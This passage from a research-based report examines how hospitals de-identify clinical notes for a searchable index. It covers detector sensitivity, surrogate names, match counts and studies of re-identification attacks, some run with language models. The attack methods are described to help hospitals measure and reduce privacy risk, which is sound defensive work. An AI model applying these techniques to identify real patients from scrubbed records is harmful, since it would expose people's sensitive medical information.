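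The most useful result for a hospital is the effect of requiring detectors to agree before anything is removed from the e-mails. When Maier and colleagues required two detectors to agree, sensitivity for names fell from 0.9906 to 0.8310, the number of names left in clear text rose from 152 to 1,816, and linkage rose from 0.93% to 5.09%. When all the detectors had to agree, linkage reached 25.51%. In a newsletter post about *The Text Beside the Image* (2026), Maier concludes that money is better spent on finding identifiers than on cleverer replacements.

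These two attacks used only name frequencies and the similarity of surrounding words. Neither involved searching the web or comparing clinical facts with what an acquaintance might know, and the dates were left unshifted. The results show that good detection protects names well, but a separate test is needed to find out whether someone could recognise the 47-year-old woman from her illness and two admissions.

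### Hiding a missed name among invented ones

Replacing identifiers with surrogates, a strategy called "hiding in plain sight", makes a missed name hard to tell from the invented ones around it, whereas a name left among placeholders is obviously real. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the strategy kept human readers from spotting about 70% of the leaked identifiers.

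An attacker can do better with a "parrot attack", which trains a detector to imitate the hospital's and runs it on the released notes. The imitation tends to detect the surrogates, because they replaced names that the original detector found, and to miss the names that the original missed. A name that a careful reader notices but the imitation misses is therefore probably real. Carrell, Cronkite and colleagues (2019), in *The machine giveth and the machine taketh away*, tried this on notes from a US health system and exposed about two-thirds of the leaked identifiers.

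How much this matters depends on who gets the text. *A new paradigm for accelerating clinical data science at Stanford Medicine* (2020) argues that the attack is unrealistic for Stanford's research data, because the attacker would have to break into a secure data centre and obtain the data used to train the detector. Someone who copies a hospital's whole index has already met the first of these conditions. The attack would be much harder for a clinician who sees a few passages at a time.

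Consistent surrogates can also make a missed name stand out. If a note calls the patient Maria Lopez nine times and Anna Schmidt once, Anna Schmidt is probably her real name. Osborne and colleagues tested a method that picks a new surrogate about half the time, so that a missed name looks like one more surrogate. In simulations where the detector missed 0.1% of identifiers, the share of notes with an exposed identifier fell from 27.1% to 0.1%. At a higher miss rate, it fell only from 94.2% to 57.7%. They counted a note as exposed when the real identifiers outnumbered the most repeated surrogate, so the figures come from a statistical rule rather than from people trying to find names. The method also makes one patient look like several, so it is poorly suited to an assistant that has to follow a patient's history.

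### Checking a sample by hand

To measure sensitivity, a hospital needs a gold standard, which is a set of notes in which people have marked every identifier. Usually two people mark each note independently and a third settles their disagreements. The second reader is worth having because one person can miss identifiers. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025), clinicians at an English hospital group double-marked records, and every disagreement arose because one of them had overlooked an identifier.

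A second reader does not help if both readers overlook the same identifier. Palacios and colleagues found that this had happened with hospital-specific identifiers, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, its building names and its operating room codes. Three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the 100 notes. With a standard prompt listing HIPAA's 18 categories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 of them, including 61 that were specific to the institution: 38 abbreviations, 15 building or facility names and 8 department or clinic codes.

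The researchers then added four kinds of local identifier to the prompt, with examples. The model recovered 48 of the 61, and overall sensitivity rose from 95.8% to 97.5%. But precision, the share of its deletions that were correct, fell from 88.1% to 80.7%. Telling the model what to keep, such as drug doses and lab values, raised precision to 82.9% but slightly lowered sensitivity.

The models had removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked as identifiers. An expert reviewed 49 of these and confirmed that all were identifiers. The team then corrected the annotations in the ten notes where models and annotators disagreed most, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. On those ten notes, the standard prompt's measured sensitivity dropped from 97.2% to 84.7%, although its output had not changed. The prompt that named the local identifiers scored 98.0%.

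The size of this drop is not typical, because the researchers chose the ten notes where the problem was worst. They also wrote the improved prompt after studying errors in the same 100 notes, so it may do less well on new ones. The expert's 49 confirmations covered only 22 different terms, so some of the 414 items could still be true mistakes. Even so, the result suggests that a hospital can easily check its annotations by having a language model list everything it would remove that the human annotators did not mark, then asking someone who knows the site to review the list.

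How much a local identifier reveals depends on who reads it and how specific it is. Users of the hospital's own assistant already know which hospital it is, so they learn nothing from "TCH". An outside model provider might learn the hospital's name from the text. The name of a small specialist clinic could narrow down the patients considerably.

### Patients and notes that the tools handle badly

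A tool can have high average sensitivity and still protect some patients much less than others. Suppose it finds 99% of identifiers for nine in ten patients and 80% for the rest. If every patient has the same number of identifiers, its overall sensitivity would be about 97%, but identifiers in the second group would be 20 times as likely to remain in the notes.

Zambare and colleagues trained models on notes with US names, addresses and phone numbers, then replaced these with details typical of other cultures, leaving the notes in English. BERT's sensitivity fell from 99% to 83% for French details, 80% for Mandarin and Hindi, 77% for Spanish and 75% for Bengali. The prompted Llama-70B kept its sensitivity at 95% or higher but deleted more ordinary text. Differences between masculine and feminine names were generally under five percentage points.

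More varied training data largely closed the gap. When Zambare and colleagues trained BERT on invented identifiers from all five cultures, it found at least 99.8% of the identifiers from each. It still found at least 98.1% when they left the tested culture out of the training data. Because the identifiers came from a software library, a hospital would need to confirm the improvement with its own patients' names.

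Identifiers can be even harder to find in notes written in languages other than English. In the tests by Maier and colleagues, the 13-detector union found 98.9% of all identifiers in English, 86.8% in Chinese and 61.4% in Arabic. The gap was smaller for people's names, of which it found 99.1%, 93.2% and 87.8%.

Sensitivity also varies with the type of note. The Belgian tagger found 98.9% of identifying text in hospital notes but only 87.0% in notes from a general practice. A second version, which Hellemans and colleagues trained only on synthetic notes, did worse in the hospital (96.1%) but better in the general practice (90.3%), possibly because it had not learned one hospital's style of note-writing. Locations are often missed, and none of the four large language models that Posada and colleagues tested found more than 66% of them. A hospital should therefore report sensitivity separately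 by type of identifier, type of note, language and patient group. It has to do this before it discards the original notes, because de-identification removes the names and languages that define some of the groups.

### Clinical facts that disappear or change

A tool can mistake a disease named after a person for a patient's name, or a test result for a record number. These errors don't harm privacy, but they make the index less useful. If the tool deletes the woman's diagnosis, a clinician searching for similar cases may not find her record.

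Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, had a computer scientist and a physician review 500 wrong deletions from each of several tools. On hospital discharge summaries, 252 to 444 of the 500 deletions changed something clinically relevant, depending on the tool. Physicians rated most of these changes as serious.

On a second set of notes, referral letters to rheumatologists, the language model Llama 3.3's wrong deletions were the most likely to change a clinical fact. In a sample of 500, 89 did, compared with 14 of 500 for a combination of a trained tagger and rules. However, the language model made only 2,404 wrong deletions in total, while the combination made 29,609. Scaling up the samples suggests that the combination damaged more clinical facts overall, about 830 compared with about 430.

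Language models can also add text to the records they redact. Kuo and colleagues found that Gemma-7b, a small model, invented past injuries and recommended treatments. Llama-3-8B, another small model, found 99% of identifiers, but more than 90% of what it removed was not an identifier. The researchers saw no invented text from GPT-4. All of these models are now old, but a hospital that runs a small model locally should still check for invented text. One way to prevent it is to have the model only list the identifiers it finds and use ordinary software to replace them, so that the model never rewrites the note.

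Automatic scores are a poor substitute for a clinician's review of de-identified notes. One score measures whether software assigns the same diagnosis codes to a note before and after de-identification. Aghakasiri and colleagues found almost no correlation between this score and human judgements on discharge summaries. Deleting a test result or family history can change a patient's treatment without changing the diagnosis codes.

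### Surrogates or placeholders in a search index

Published tests do not establish whether surrogates or placeholders keep notes more useful. Maier and colleagues gave the de-identified discharge letters to models without retraining them. The score for identifying which section of a letter a passage came from was 0.749 on the original text, and fell by 0.072 with surrogates and 0.038 with placeholders. In a test of whether a name-finding model marked the same items as before, surrogates scored 0.611 and placeholders 0.004, mainly because the model does not recognise [PERSON] as a name. Extracting medications from text with surrogates worked about as well as from the original when most detectors had to agree on each deletion, and slightly worse when any one detector was enough. Needless deletions affected the results more than the form of replacement did. In *Surrogate Substitution Preserves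 PHI Detectability*, Bao (2026) likewise found that diagnosis-coding accuracy changed by at most one percentage point with either form. None of these tests measured whether a search still returns the right patients.

There is some evidence that surrogates protect privacy better than placeholders. Maier and colleagues gave a language model a passage and ten candidate names, one of them correct. On the court judgments, it chose correctly 11% of the time with surrogates, close to guessing, and 34% with placeholders. The researchers think the model had memorised the public judgments in training and that the invented names misled it. On the discharge letters, which are not public, it did no better than guessing with either surrogates or placeholders. An attacker who knows which names are surrogates can also replace them with placeholders. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a smaller test in which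 the model Claude recovered none of the original values from 100 messages with surrogates, though with so few messages the true success rate could still be as high as 3%.

The stronger argument for surrogates is that they help hide names the detectors missed. *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* recommends replacement over removal for this reason, including for text that will be turned into embeddings. This protection matters most against insiders, model providers and anyone who copies the index. A user who sees only a few short passages is less likely to notice a name that doesn't match the others. Using consistent surrogates adds little linkage risk if the index already uses patient codes.

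Clinicians may mistake a surrogate for a real name and confuse a retrieved case about "Maria Lopez" with a Maria Lopez on the ward. The interface should therefore clearly label the names as invented. The software should also remove names from the clinician's question before searching. Otherwise, a keyword search for a real patient could return a stranger's record that uses her name as a surrogate, or a passage where the detectors missed her real name.

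For most hospital indexes, consistent surrogates with a clear label are probably safer, because any detector will miss some names. Placeholders that state a role, such as [PATIENT] or [SURGEON], make more sense if hand checks find almost no missed names and a mix-up between patients is the greater danger. A hospital can compare the two by building a small index with each method from the same notes, running the same questions on both, and having clinicians judge the retrieved cases.

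## Counting how many patients fit the details that remain

Even after software removes every name, a record still contains the facts that make it useful to a clinician, and very few people may fit them all. A hospital can measure this by choosing a population, listing the details that a particular attacker might know, and counting the people who fit every one. This number is the match count, k.

The approach grew out of a privacy standard for tables of personal data. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) defines a table as k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers appears in at least k records, so k can be no larger than the smallest group of matching records. If one patient among 200,000 has a unique combination, the table is only 1-anonymous, even if each other combination appears in thousands of records.

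k-anonymity counts records in the released data. A related standard, k-map, counts the people in the outside world who could fit each record. That is closer to the problem an attacker faces, but Sweeney considered it extremely difficult for a data holder to check, because it cannot know what other sources contain.

### The count for one patient

For the 47-year-old woman in the fictional hospital, a rough count multiplies the size of the index by the share of patients who fit each detail:

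| Detail added | Share who fit | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 200,000 |
| Female | 52% | 104,000 |
| Aged 45 to 49 | 7% | 7,280 |
| Has the rare condition | 1 in 500 | about 15 |
| Second admission in a given quarter | 1 in 10 | about 1.5 |

The last figure is an average, since the actual number of matches must be a whole number. Suppose exactly 15 women fit the first three details and she is one of them. Each of the other 14 has a one in ten chance of a second admission in the same quarter as hers. The chance that none of them had one, leaving her as the only match, is 0.9^14, or about 23%. Averaged over every possible number of matches, someone who picks at random from the women who fit all the details would pick her about half the time.

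The count depends heavily on how precise each detail is. Her record gives her exact age, which Safe Harbor permits. If the 7,280 women are spread evenly over the five years of age, her age and condition alone narrow the count to about three. A vaguer date lets more women fit. If the record gives only the year of her second admission, as Safe Harbor requires, and second admissions are equally common in each quarter, about six of the 15 women fit.

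### Details that go together

Multiplying overall rates assumes that the details are independent, so that knowing one does not change the probability of another. Medical details rarely behave like this. The correct calculation uses the rate among people who already fit the earlier details:

k ≈ N × P(female) × P(45–49, given female) × P(condition, given both) × P(second admission, given all three)

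N is the size of the population. If the condition is most common in middle-aged women and affects 1 in 100 of them, 73 women fit the first three details. If it mostly affects children and only 1 in 5,000 middle-aged women has it, one or two women fit. The condition may also lead to readmission. If 3 in 10 of the original 15 women had a second admission in that quarter, four or five would fit all the details.

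Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, shows the problem with a table of 12 people. Six are white and five are women, so if race and sex were independent, we would expect two or three white women, but the table has one.

A hospital can avoid the assumption by filtering its actual records for all the details at once. It should count patients rather than admissions, or one person with five stays will be counted as five people. It should also repeat the count for each kind of attacker.

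### Facts in the notes

Filtering is easy for details that already have their own fields, such as age, sex, diagnosis codes, and the department and date attached to each passage, but it does not work directly on free text. Ford and colleagues point out that nobody can quantify the risk from a document until a person has read it or software has turned it into structured data, because each document contains a different set of facts.

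A hospital therefore needs a tool that extracts facts from its notes and adds them to the table as new columns. The tool will find only the kinds of fact it was designed to find. Ford and colleagues give the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. Software that extracts diagnoses and drugs would miss this, but a neighbour would recognise it at once. Each further detail can only lower the number of people who fit, so a count based on codes alone will often be too high.

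Few studies have measured how often such details occur. Ford and colleagues describe a study by DataLoch, a Scottish research data service, that searched a year of discharge summaries from three Edinburgh hospitals. Some details, such as a divorce or the ages of a patient's children, would not identify a patient on their own, but several records from the same patient increased the risk of identification.

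Language models can also estimate a match count directly from text. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) introduces BRANCH, a method for people who have no database to search. A model identifies which personal details depend on one another, estimates each probability from population statistics it has learned, and multiplies the results. Without the first step, models tend to treat linked traits, such as autism and social anxiety, as unrelated.

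In tests on Reddit posts and ChatGPT conversations, BRANCH's estimates were within a factor of five of the researchers' own figure about 73% of the time. This is too imprecise for enforcing a minimum group size, because if the true count were 11, any estimate from 3 to 55 would count as correct. Newer models may be more accurate. A hospital can count the matches in its own records, so it needs an estimate only for the population outside them.

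### Unique in the hospital or in the region

Suppose the woman is the only patient in the index who fits a set of details, but two women treated elsewhere in the region also fit them. Her match count is 1 within the index and 3 across the region. A stranger who reads her record and finds all three women has a one-in-three chance of naming the right one. Her colleague, who knows which hospital treated her, can rule out the other two.

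*Evaluating re-identification risks scores in publicly available clinical trial datasets* (Rodriguez, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard names for these two situations. In the "prosecutor" scenario, the attacker knows the target is in the data, so the analyst counts matches within the data. In the "journalist" scenario, the attacker tries to identify anyone in the data by matching it to another source, so the analyst counts matches in that source.

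For a hospital assistant, the prosecutor scenario is usually the one to plan for, because relatives, colleagues and staff often know where a patient was treated. If the index holds only a sample of the hospital's patients, they cannot be sure the patient is in it, so it is better to count matches among everyone the hospital could have sampled. A hospital that is unsure which population to use can count matches in the index. As long as everyone in the index also belongs to the wider population, the index count cannot be larger than the wider count, so any error will overstate the risk.

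The hospital then has to summarise thousands of match counts. Rodriguez and colleagues calculated the share of people in groups below a chosen size, the risk in the smallest group, and the average risk across groups for 70 trial datasets that their owners had shared as anonymised or de-identified. The datasets contained a median of four identifiers, and the mean scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers did not try to identify anyone, so these scores describe how detailed the data are, not how many attacks would succeed. For a large index, the share of patients in groups below the minimum size is the most useful score, because the smallest group will almost always contain one person.

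### Matching hospital data to public sources

The best-known estimates of uniqueness concern the US population and use no medical details. From 1990 census data, Sweeney estimated that 87% of Americans had a unique combination of sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code. Golle repeated the estimate in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006) and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He could not explain why his 1990 figure was lower than Sweeney's because he lacked details of her method.

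The census does not publish birthdays, so Golle assumed they are spread evenly over the year. If n people in a ZIP code share a sex and a birth year, the expected number whose birthday no one else in the group shares is n × (364/365)^(n−1). When he used the year of birth instead of the full date, he found that only 0.2% of people were unique.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the most famous re-identification of a patient. In 1997 Sweeney looked for William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, in state employees' insurance records after the state had removed the names. She bought the voter list for Cambridge, where he lived, for $20. Sweeney reports that six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of those three who lived in his ZIP code.

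However, the list was incomplete. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, points out that it named 54,805 people in a city of about 99,000, so another man with the same birthday could have lived nearby without registering. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code. The chance that none of the other 173 shared Weld's birthday is (364/365)^173, or 62%. Barth-Jones argues that press coverage made the match secure. Weld had collapsed in public, and newspapers reported the hospital, dates, tests and diagnosis. A patient's colleague may know similar details.

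Later studies used news reports deliberately. For *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* (2015), Sweeney bought Washington State's file of 648,384 hospital stays for $50. She searched local newspapers for people who had gone to hospital, mostly after road accidents and assaults, and looked up their ZIP codes and birth dates in public records. A program compared these details with the file. Of 81 people, 35 matched exactly one stay, 21 matched two or more and 25 matched none. A reporter reached eight of the 35, and all eight matches were correct. Ten of the 35 records contained potentially sensitive information, such as drug dependency or a sexually transmitted disease, and most of those ten described road accidents.

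Yoo, Thaler and colleagues, in *Risks to Patient Privacy*, repeated the attack in two other states, then removed details from the files to approximate Safe Harbor and tried again:

| Data | People in news stories | Matched to one record | Matched after further redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, hospital stays | 81 | 35 (43%) | not tested |
| Maine, hospital stays | 244 | 69 (28%) | 8 (3%) |
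| Vermont, emergency visits | 47 | 16 (34%) | 5 (11%) |

The redaction greatly reduced matches but did not prevent all of them. The Maine version still contained codes for seven larger towns, which Safe Harbor would also remove, so full compliance might have left fewer matches. The researchers did not contact patients in Maine or Vermont to check whether the matches were right. The percentages also do not apply to patients in general, because few people's hospital visits are reported in a newspaper.

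A unique match is not always correct. In Maine, Yoo and colleagues matched 47 people to exactly one record using only age, sex, town, hospital and quarter of admission, but only 26 of those matches held up when they compared injuries and other details. In Vermont, the demographic fields alone singled out only two people. Adding diagnoses, length of stay and discharge status, the kinds of details that fill a search index, raised the total to 16.

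Uniqueness is also a poor predictor of how often an attack succeeds. In Maine, 53.6% of records were unique on the five basic fields, and 33.7% were unique without the quarter field. In Vermont, which groups ages and ZIP codes, only 1.7% were unique, yet the attack succeeded more often. Yoo and colleagues think this is because the Vermont file covered emergency visits, so people taken to hospital after an accident were more likely to be in it.

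### How quickly the count falls

A person who uses the assistant may learn about a patient gradually. Weatherhead and colleagues measured the effect of gradual disclosure by simulating chatbot conversations. They sampled 5,000 patients from a set of 133,262 generated by Synthea, a program that creates artificial health records. For each sampled patient, they disclosed up to 11 details one at a time, counting after each how many of the 133,262 matched everything disclosed so far.

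The main version followed the order in which doctors usually present a case: age to the nearest decade, sex, race, ethnicity, marital status, main diagnosis, second diagnosis, main medication, whether the patient had had a procedure, whether they had an allergy, and the year of the first recorded visit. None of these is on the Safe Harbor list. About 73% of the sampled patients had all 11 details, and the rest had eight to ten.

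The median number of patients who fit the description fell to about 13,700 after the first detail and reached single digits by the seventh or eighth. By the end, the description fit only one patient in 64.6% of cases, fewer than five in 79.9%, and fewer than 11 in 86.2%.

Weatherhead and colleagues also tried a random order, with 30 shuffles for each patient, and an order that put the rarest details first:

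| Order of disclosure | Median steps until fewer than five fit |
|---|---|
| Usual case presentation | 7 |
| Random | 8 |
| Rarest details first | 4 |

The final percentages were identical in all three versions because the order of the details doesn't change which patients match all of them. In the fictional hospital, starting with the woman's sex leaves 104,000 patients, while starting with her condition leaves 400, but both orders end at about 1.5 patients. A user who stops early learns much more by starting with the condition. Searches for similar patients work much like this, since the user usually begins with the unusual diagnosis.

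These results show how quickly ordinary details reduce the number of matching patients, but the exact percentages may not hold for real patients. Synthea generates many attributes independently, whereas real illnesses and treatments cluster. Common pairs, such as diabetes and the drug metformin, would leave more people in a group than the simulation suggests, and rare combinations would leave fewer. Ethnicity caused one of the largest drops, but Synthea records ancestry in fine detail. Maine's hospital file has only three values for ethnicity, so the drop there would probably be smaller.

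Other simplifications probably made the simulated patients seem harder to re-identify than real ones. Weatherhead and colleagues disclosed at most two diagnoses and one drug for each patient, and reduced procedures and allergies to yes or no. They left out laboratory values and everything that appears only in free text, such as nurses' observations and family circumstances. They conclude that they don't know whether the simulation overstates or understates the risk overall.

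Even when only one synthetic patient fits the details, an attacker would need a source that lists real people with the same details to identify someone. Weatherhead and colleagues found no published case of anyone re-identifying a patient from a clinical conversation with a language model, though they attribute this to how new the technology is.

### What a match count misses

Even a large group does not prevent attribute disclosure if everyone in it shares the same sensitive fact. An example table in Sweeney's 2002 paper is 2-anonymous, but the two Black women in it who were born in 1965 both have hypertension.

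Stricter standards address this. The l-diversity standard requires each group to contain several different values of the sensitive fact, and t-closeness requires the mix of values in each group to resemble the mix in the whole dataset. Both would be hard to achieve in an index for finding similar patients, because patients with the same rare condition often have the same complications and treatments, which are what the clinician wants to see.

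The count also covers only the details on the hospital's list. Suppose 11 women fit the list, but the colleague also knows that the patient broke her wrist last winter. If the notes mention the injury, the colleague may be able to narrow the 11 records to one. Sweeney assumed that a data holder could identify every field that appears in outside sources, and acknowledged that people may be easier to identify if the holder gets this wrong. The assumption is reasonable for a table of ten columns but not for years of notes.

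Mistakes in auxiliary information sometimes keep a patient from being identified. The colleague may misremember when the woman was away, or the hospital may have recorded a diagnosis under another code. The colleague's search then finds nothing, or finds a different woman. A wrong match can still do harm, because the colleague may believe that her co-worker has someone else's illness.

Such mistakes are not reliable protection, since a determined person can correct them. In the Washington study, Sweeney took five cases in which the program had found no match using all the details from the news story, and gave them to a temporary worker with no technical or medical training. Using free online sources, she found the right record in all five within two days. In one case, the hospital file listed a professional footballer under his club's ZIP code instead of his home's.

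Several retrieved passages about one patient may each look safe when the hospital checks them separately, but together they can fit far fewer patients. Suppose one passage describes a woman in her late forties with the rare condition, which fits about 15 patients. Another mentions only a second admission in a particular quarter, which fits 20,000 if the one in ten rate holds across the hospital. If both passages carry the same patient code, a reader can combine them and narrow the count to about 1.5.

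Someone could still link a patient's passages after the code is removed. Sweeney shows how someone can join two tables, each 2-anonymous, by matching the medical problem listed in both, and find combinations of details that belong to only one person. An unusual symptom or phrase could link two passages in the same way. The hospital should therefore calculate k for each patient from everything the index holds about her, rather than for each passage separately.

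The count should also take into account earlier versions of the index. If one version gives ages in five-year bands and the next gives exact ages but vaguer diagnoses, a user who kept passages from both can combine the exact ages with the more specific diagnoses. Sweeney's remedy is to base each new release on the previous one, so that no detail becomes more specific than it was before.

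## Testing whether a language model can link a scrubbed note to a person

A hospital can count how many patients fit a set of details, but to learn whether anyone could find those patients, it has to stage an attack. It gives a language model some de-identified notes, lets the model look for the people they describe, and checks the answers against the real identities. Small models tested on clinical notes correctly linked few patients. Researchers have also tested much stronger models on other kinds of text, and one of them named two-thirds of a group of people who had public profiles online.

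### The stages of an attack

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack into four stages. The model first extracts facts from the text and infers others, such as a patient's sex from a pregnancy. It then searches a list of people, or the web, for candidates who fit. Next, it compares the best candidates with the text in more detail. Finally, it names one of them or declines to answer, depending on how confident it is.

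The last stage matters because an attacker who guesses every time will often be wrong. Recall is the share of findable people the attacker names correctly, and precision is the share of the attacker's answers that are correct. If a model reads notes from 300 findable patients, names 30 and is right about 27, its precision is 90% and its recall is 9%. An attacker can usually raise precision by answering only when the model is very confident, but this lowers recall.

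### The NYU study

In *Paradox of De-identification*, the most detailed recent test on real clinical notes, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a large urban hospital system, and removed the identifiers with a rule-based tool called Philter. They argue that removing Safe Harbor's 18 identifiers cannot fully break the link between a note and its patient, because the medical content also depends on who the patient is.

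They set out the argument as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first influences the second. A patient's identity (I) influences sensitive details such as a birth date or ZIP code (S), medical facts (M) and apparently harmless facts such as a hobby (N). All of these shape the original note. De-identification cuts the arrow from S to the note, but two routes still connect the de-identified note (X′) to the sensitive details:

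- X′ ← M ← I → S
- X′ ← N ← I → S

In the paper's example, a note has lost its birth date and ZIP code but still records that the patient is pregnant and loves dressage. A reader can infer that she is an adult woman and probably lives in an affluent area. The paradox in the paper's title is that removing the medical details as well would protect her better but would also remove what makes the note useful.

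To measure how much information these routes carry, Jiang and colleagues trained a model to predict each patient's New York borough. They scored it by AUC, which is roughly the chance that the model ranks a patient from a given borough above one from elsewhere. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

| What the model read | AUC for predicting the borough |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 50.00 |
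| The diagnosis alone | 58.57 |
| The de-identified note | 78.35 |
| The identified note | 82.78 |

The identified notes beat guessing by 32.78 points, and de-identification lowered the score by only 4.43 points, about 14% of that margin. Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining margin to non-sensitive content. Some of it could also have come from place names that Philter missed, which would affect the score in the same way.

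The graph is a convincing argument that the risk cannot be zero, but it gives little indication of how large the risk is. A borough has hundreds of thousands of residents, and a score of 58.57 from the diagnosis alone is weak evidence even for choosing between boroughs. NIST also does not count general knowledge, such as the fact that an illness is more common in one part of a city, as a breach.

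### From six guesses to one patient

The researchers therefore tried to identify individual patients. They trained separate copies of BERT, a small language model, to predict six attributes from a de-identified note: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and whether the area's income was above the median, plus the year and month of the note. They used 80% of the patients for training, 10% for tuning and 10%, about 17,000 people, for testing. The models predicted the patient's sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time, and predicted even the month of the note better than chance.

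The simulated attacker then looked up everyone in a patient database who matched the predictions and picked one at random. The chance of success is

P(re-identification) = P(G) × 1/|Ω|

where P(G) is the probability that the matching group contains the right patient and |Ω| is the number of people in the group. If the group contains the right patient 20% of the time and has 100 members, the chance is 0.2 × 1/100, or 0.2%. The attacker can accept the model's second or third choice for an attribute as well as its first, which makes the group more likely to include the patient but also makes it larger. Jiang and colleagues tried every combination. The best one re-identified 0.34% of patients, compared with 0.0091% for the best attack that simply guessed the most common values, so the model did about 37 times better.

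They calculated P(G) by multiplying the success rates for the six attributes, which assumes that errors are independent. A model that places a patient in the wrong borough may well get the area's income wrong too, and in that case the true P(G) would be higher than the product. But patients with common attributes are probably the easiest to predict, and they fall into the largest groups, which would make the true success rate lower. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

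An employee with access to the appointment system fits the assumptions of this attack much better than a stranger does. The attacker needs notes from the same hospital, labeled with the correct answers, to train the model. A thousand notes were enough to beat guessing, but an outsider would still have to obtain them or hope that notes from another hospital work as well. The attacker also needs a database that lists every patient and all six attributes. Jiang and colleagues suggest voter lists and data breaches as sources. A voter list gives a person's sex and address, but it does not show who visited a hospital in a particular month or how they paid.

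Jiang and colleagues call their estimate of 0.34% a conservative lower bound, because a real attacker could use social media to choose within the group instead of picking at random. That description is reasonable for an attacker who already has the database, but the estimate could easily be too high for anyone else.

It could be far too low for a different kind of attacker. The six attributes allow only 2 × 6 × 10 × 12 × 2 × 2 = 5,760 combinations. If the database held all 170,283 patients, each combination would fit about 30 people on average, and even perfect predictions would pick out the right patient at most 3.4% of the time. The attack used the diagnosis only to predict demographics, not to match patients directly. The 47-year-old woman's colleague would instead start from the illness and the two absences, which together fit very few people.

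### What happens when the rate is scaled up

Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% rate to two populations. For a dataset the size of MIMIC-IV, with 50,920 patients, they estimate roughly 170 re-identifications (0.34% is 173). For the 278 million people who live in US cities, they give "over 800,000", although 0.34% of 278 million is about 945,000.

The national estimate of 945,000 has a more serious problem than rounding, because it assumes that the 0.34% success rate would hold in a larger population. The rate depends on how many people share each combination of attributes. If the population doubles and the attributes stay the same, every group doubles in size and the chance of picking the right member halves, so the expected number of correct picks hardly changes. The experiment's rate gives about 580 correct picks among 170,283 patients, and a national database with the same 5,760 combinations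 would also give about 580. A real national database would distinguish many more places than New York's boroughs, so the true number would be higher, but the experiment cannot be used to estimate it.

Small datasets have fewer patients in each group, so the rate could be higher than 0.34%. A hospital therefore has reason to measure its own index instead of using that figure.

### Earlier attacks on clinical notes

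In an older test, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, reported a much higher rate when they tried to match de-identified notes to heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. They trained one small network to convert de-identified notes into lists of numbers and another to do the same for patient profiles, so that a note and its matching profile produced similar lists. Even after the best of three de-identification tools had masked over 20% of the text, their method ranked the correct patient first among several thousand people for 9% of notes.

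The 9% comes from unusually revealing notes. For each patient, the researchers chose the note that contained the most details from the profile, which could include a birth date, an address and a record number. During development, the attack was right only 5% of the time when they used each patient's first note. Choosing revealing notes and letting the model read more of each one raised this to 90%, before any serious masking. The 9% therefore can't be compared directly with NYU's 0.34%, which came from a wider range of notes and much coarser profiles.

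Morris and colleagues also looked at why some heavily masked notes still led to the right patient. About half of these matches came from quasi-identifiers. In one case, age, sex and city of origin were enough, because nobody else in the database shared all three.

A newer kind of attack tries to fill in the blanks. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, used software that searches a collection of background documents for passages relevant to each masked item and has a language model guess the missing words. The design is itself a form of RAG. One of their three test sets consisted of 298 synthetic clinical notes about 85 invented patients. After filling in the blanks, a second model ranked the 85 names by how well they fitted each note. These are the results with the better of two models at restoring the clinical text:

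| Background documents | Masked items restored exactly | Correct name among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 62.4% |
| Structured records of 1,146 synthetic patients, including the 85 | 18.9% | 62.1% |
| Those records and all the original notes except the one under attack | 42.3% | 77.9% |
| Those records and all the original notes | 90.9% | 98.7% |

Random guessing would put the correct name in the top ten about 12% of the time, but the ranking model did so 57% of the time on masked notes, before any blanks were filled in. Charpentier and Lison warn that synthetic notes may contain artefacts that reveal the patient's identity, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages themselves. In the third row, which matters most in practice, other unmasked notes helped the model restore a masked one, so a few notes accidentally left in a hospital's index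 with their identifiers intact could weaken the protection of the rest.

Stronger reasoning helps an attacker most when the attacker has relevant information. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, repeated the attack on 127 court cases and combined guesses made in several different orders. Switching to a reasoning model raised exact restorations from 48.7% to 57.2% when the documents included the original judgments, but only from 14.5% to 15.3% with general background documents.

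Hospital staff who can search the original charts may be able to link a scrubbed note to a patient without a language model. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) considers an intruder who copies an unusual phrase from a de-identified document and searches the originals for it. For example, if "fell from a ladder while picking quinces" appears in only one chart, a text search finds the patient. The test counts a document as linked if fewer than k originals contain the chosen phrases, with k set to 2 or 5. Removing names leaves rare phrases unchanged, so the proposed defence is to have a language model reword them.

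The result also depends on which facts the attacker knows. In *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025), the simulated attacker knew three claims from each original record and tried to find the sanitised version. The success rate depended on whether the claims came from the beginning or the end of the record, possibly because details that tend to come early, such as age, are easier to sanitise. A hospital that tests only one set of known facts could therefore underestimate or overestimate the risk.

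### What agents with web search can do

None of these attacks had access to online search. Recent language models can act as agents that plan and run a series of searches by themselves, and several studies have tested them on non-medical text.

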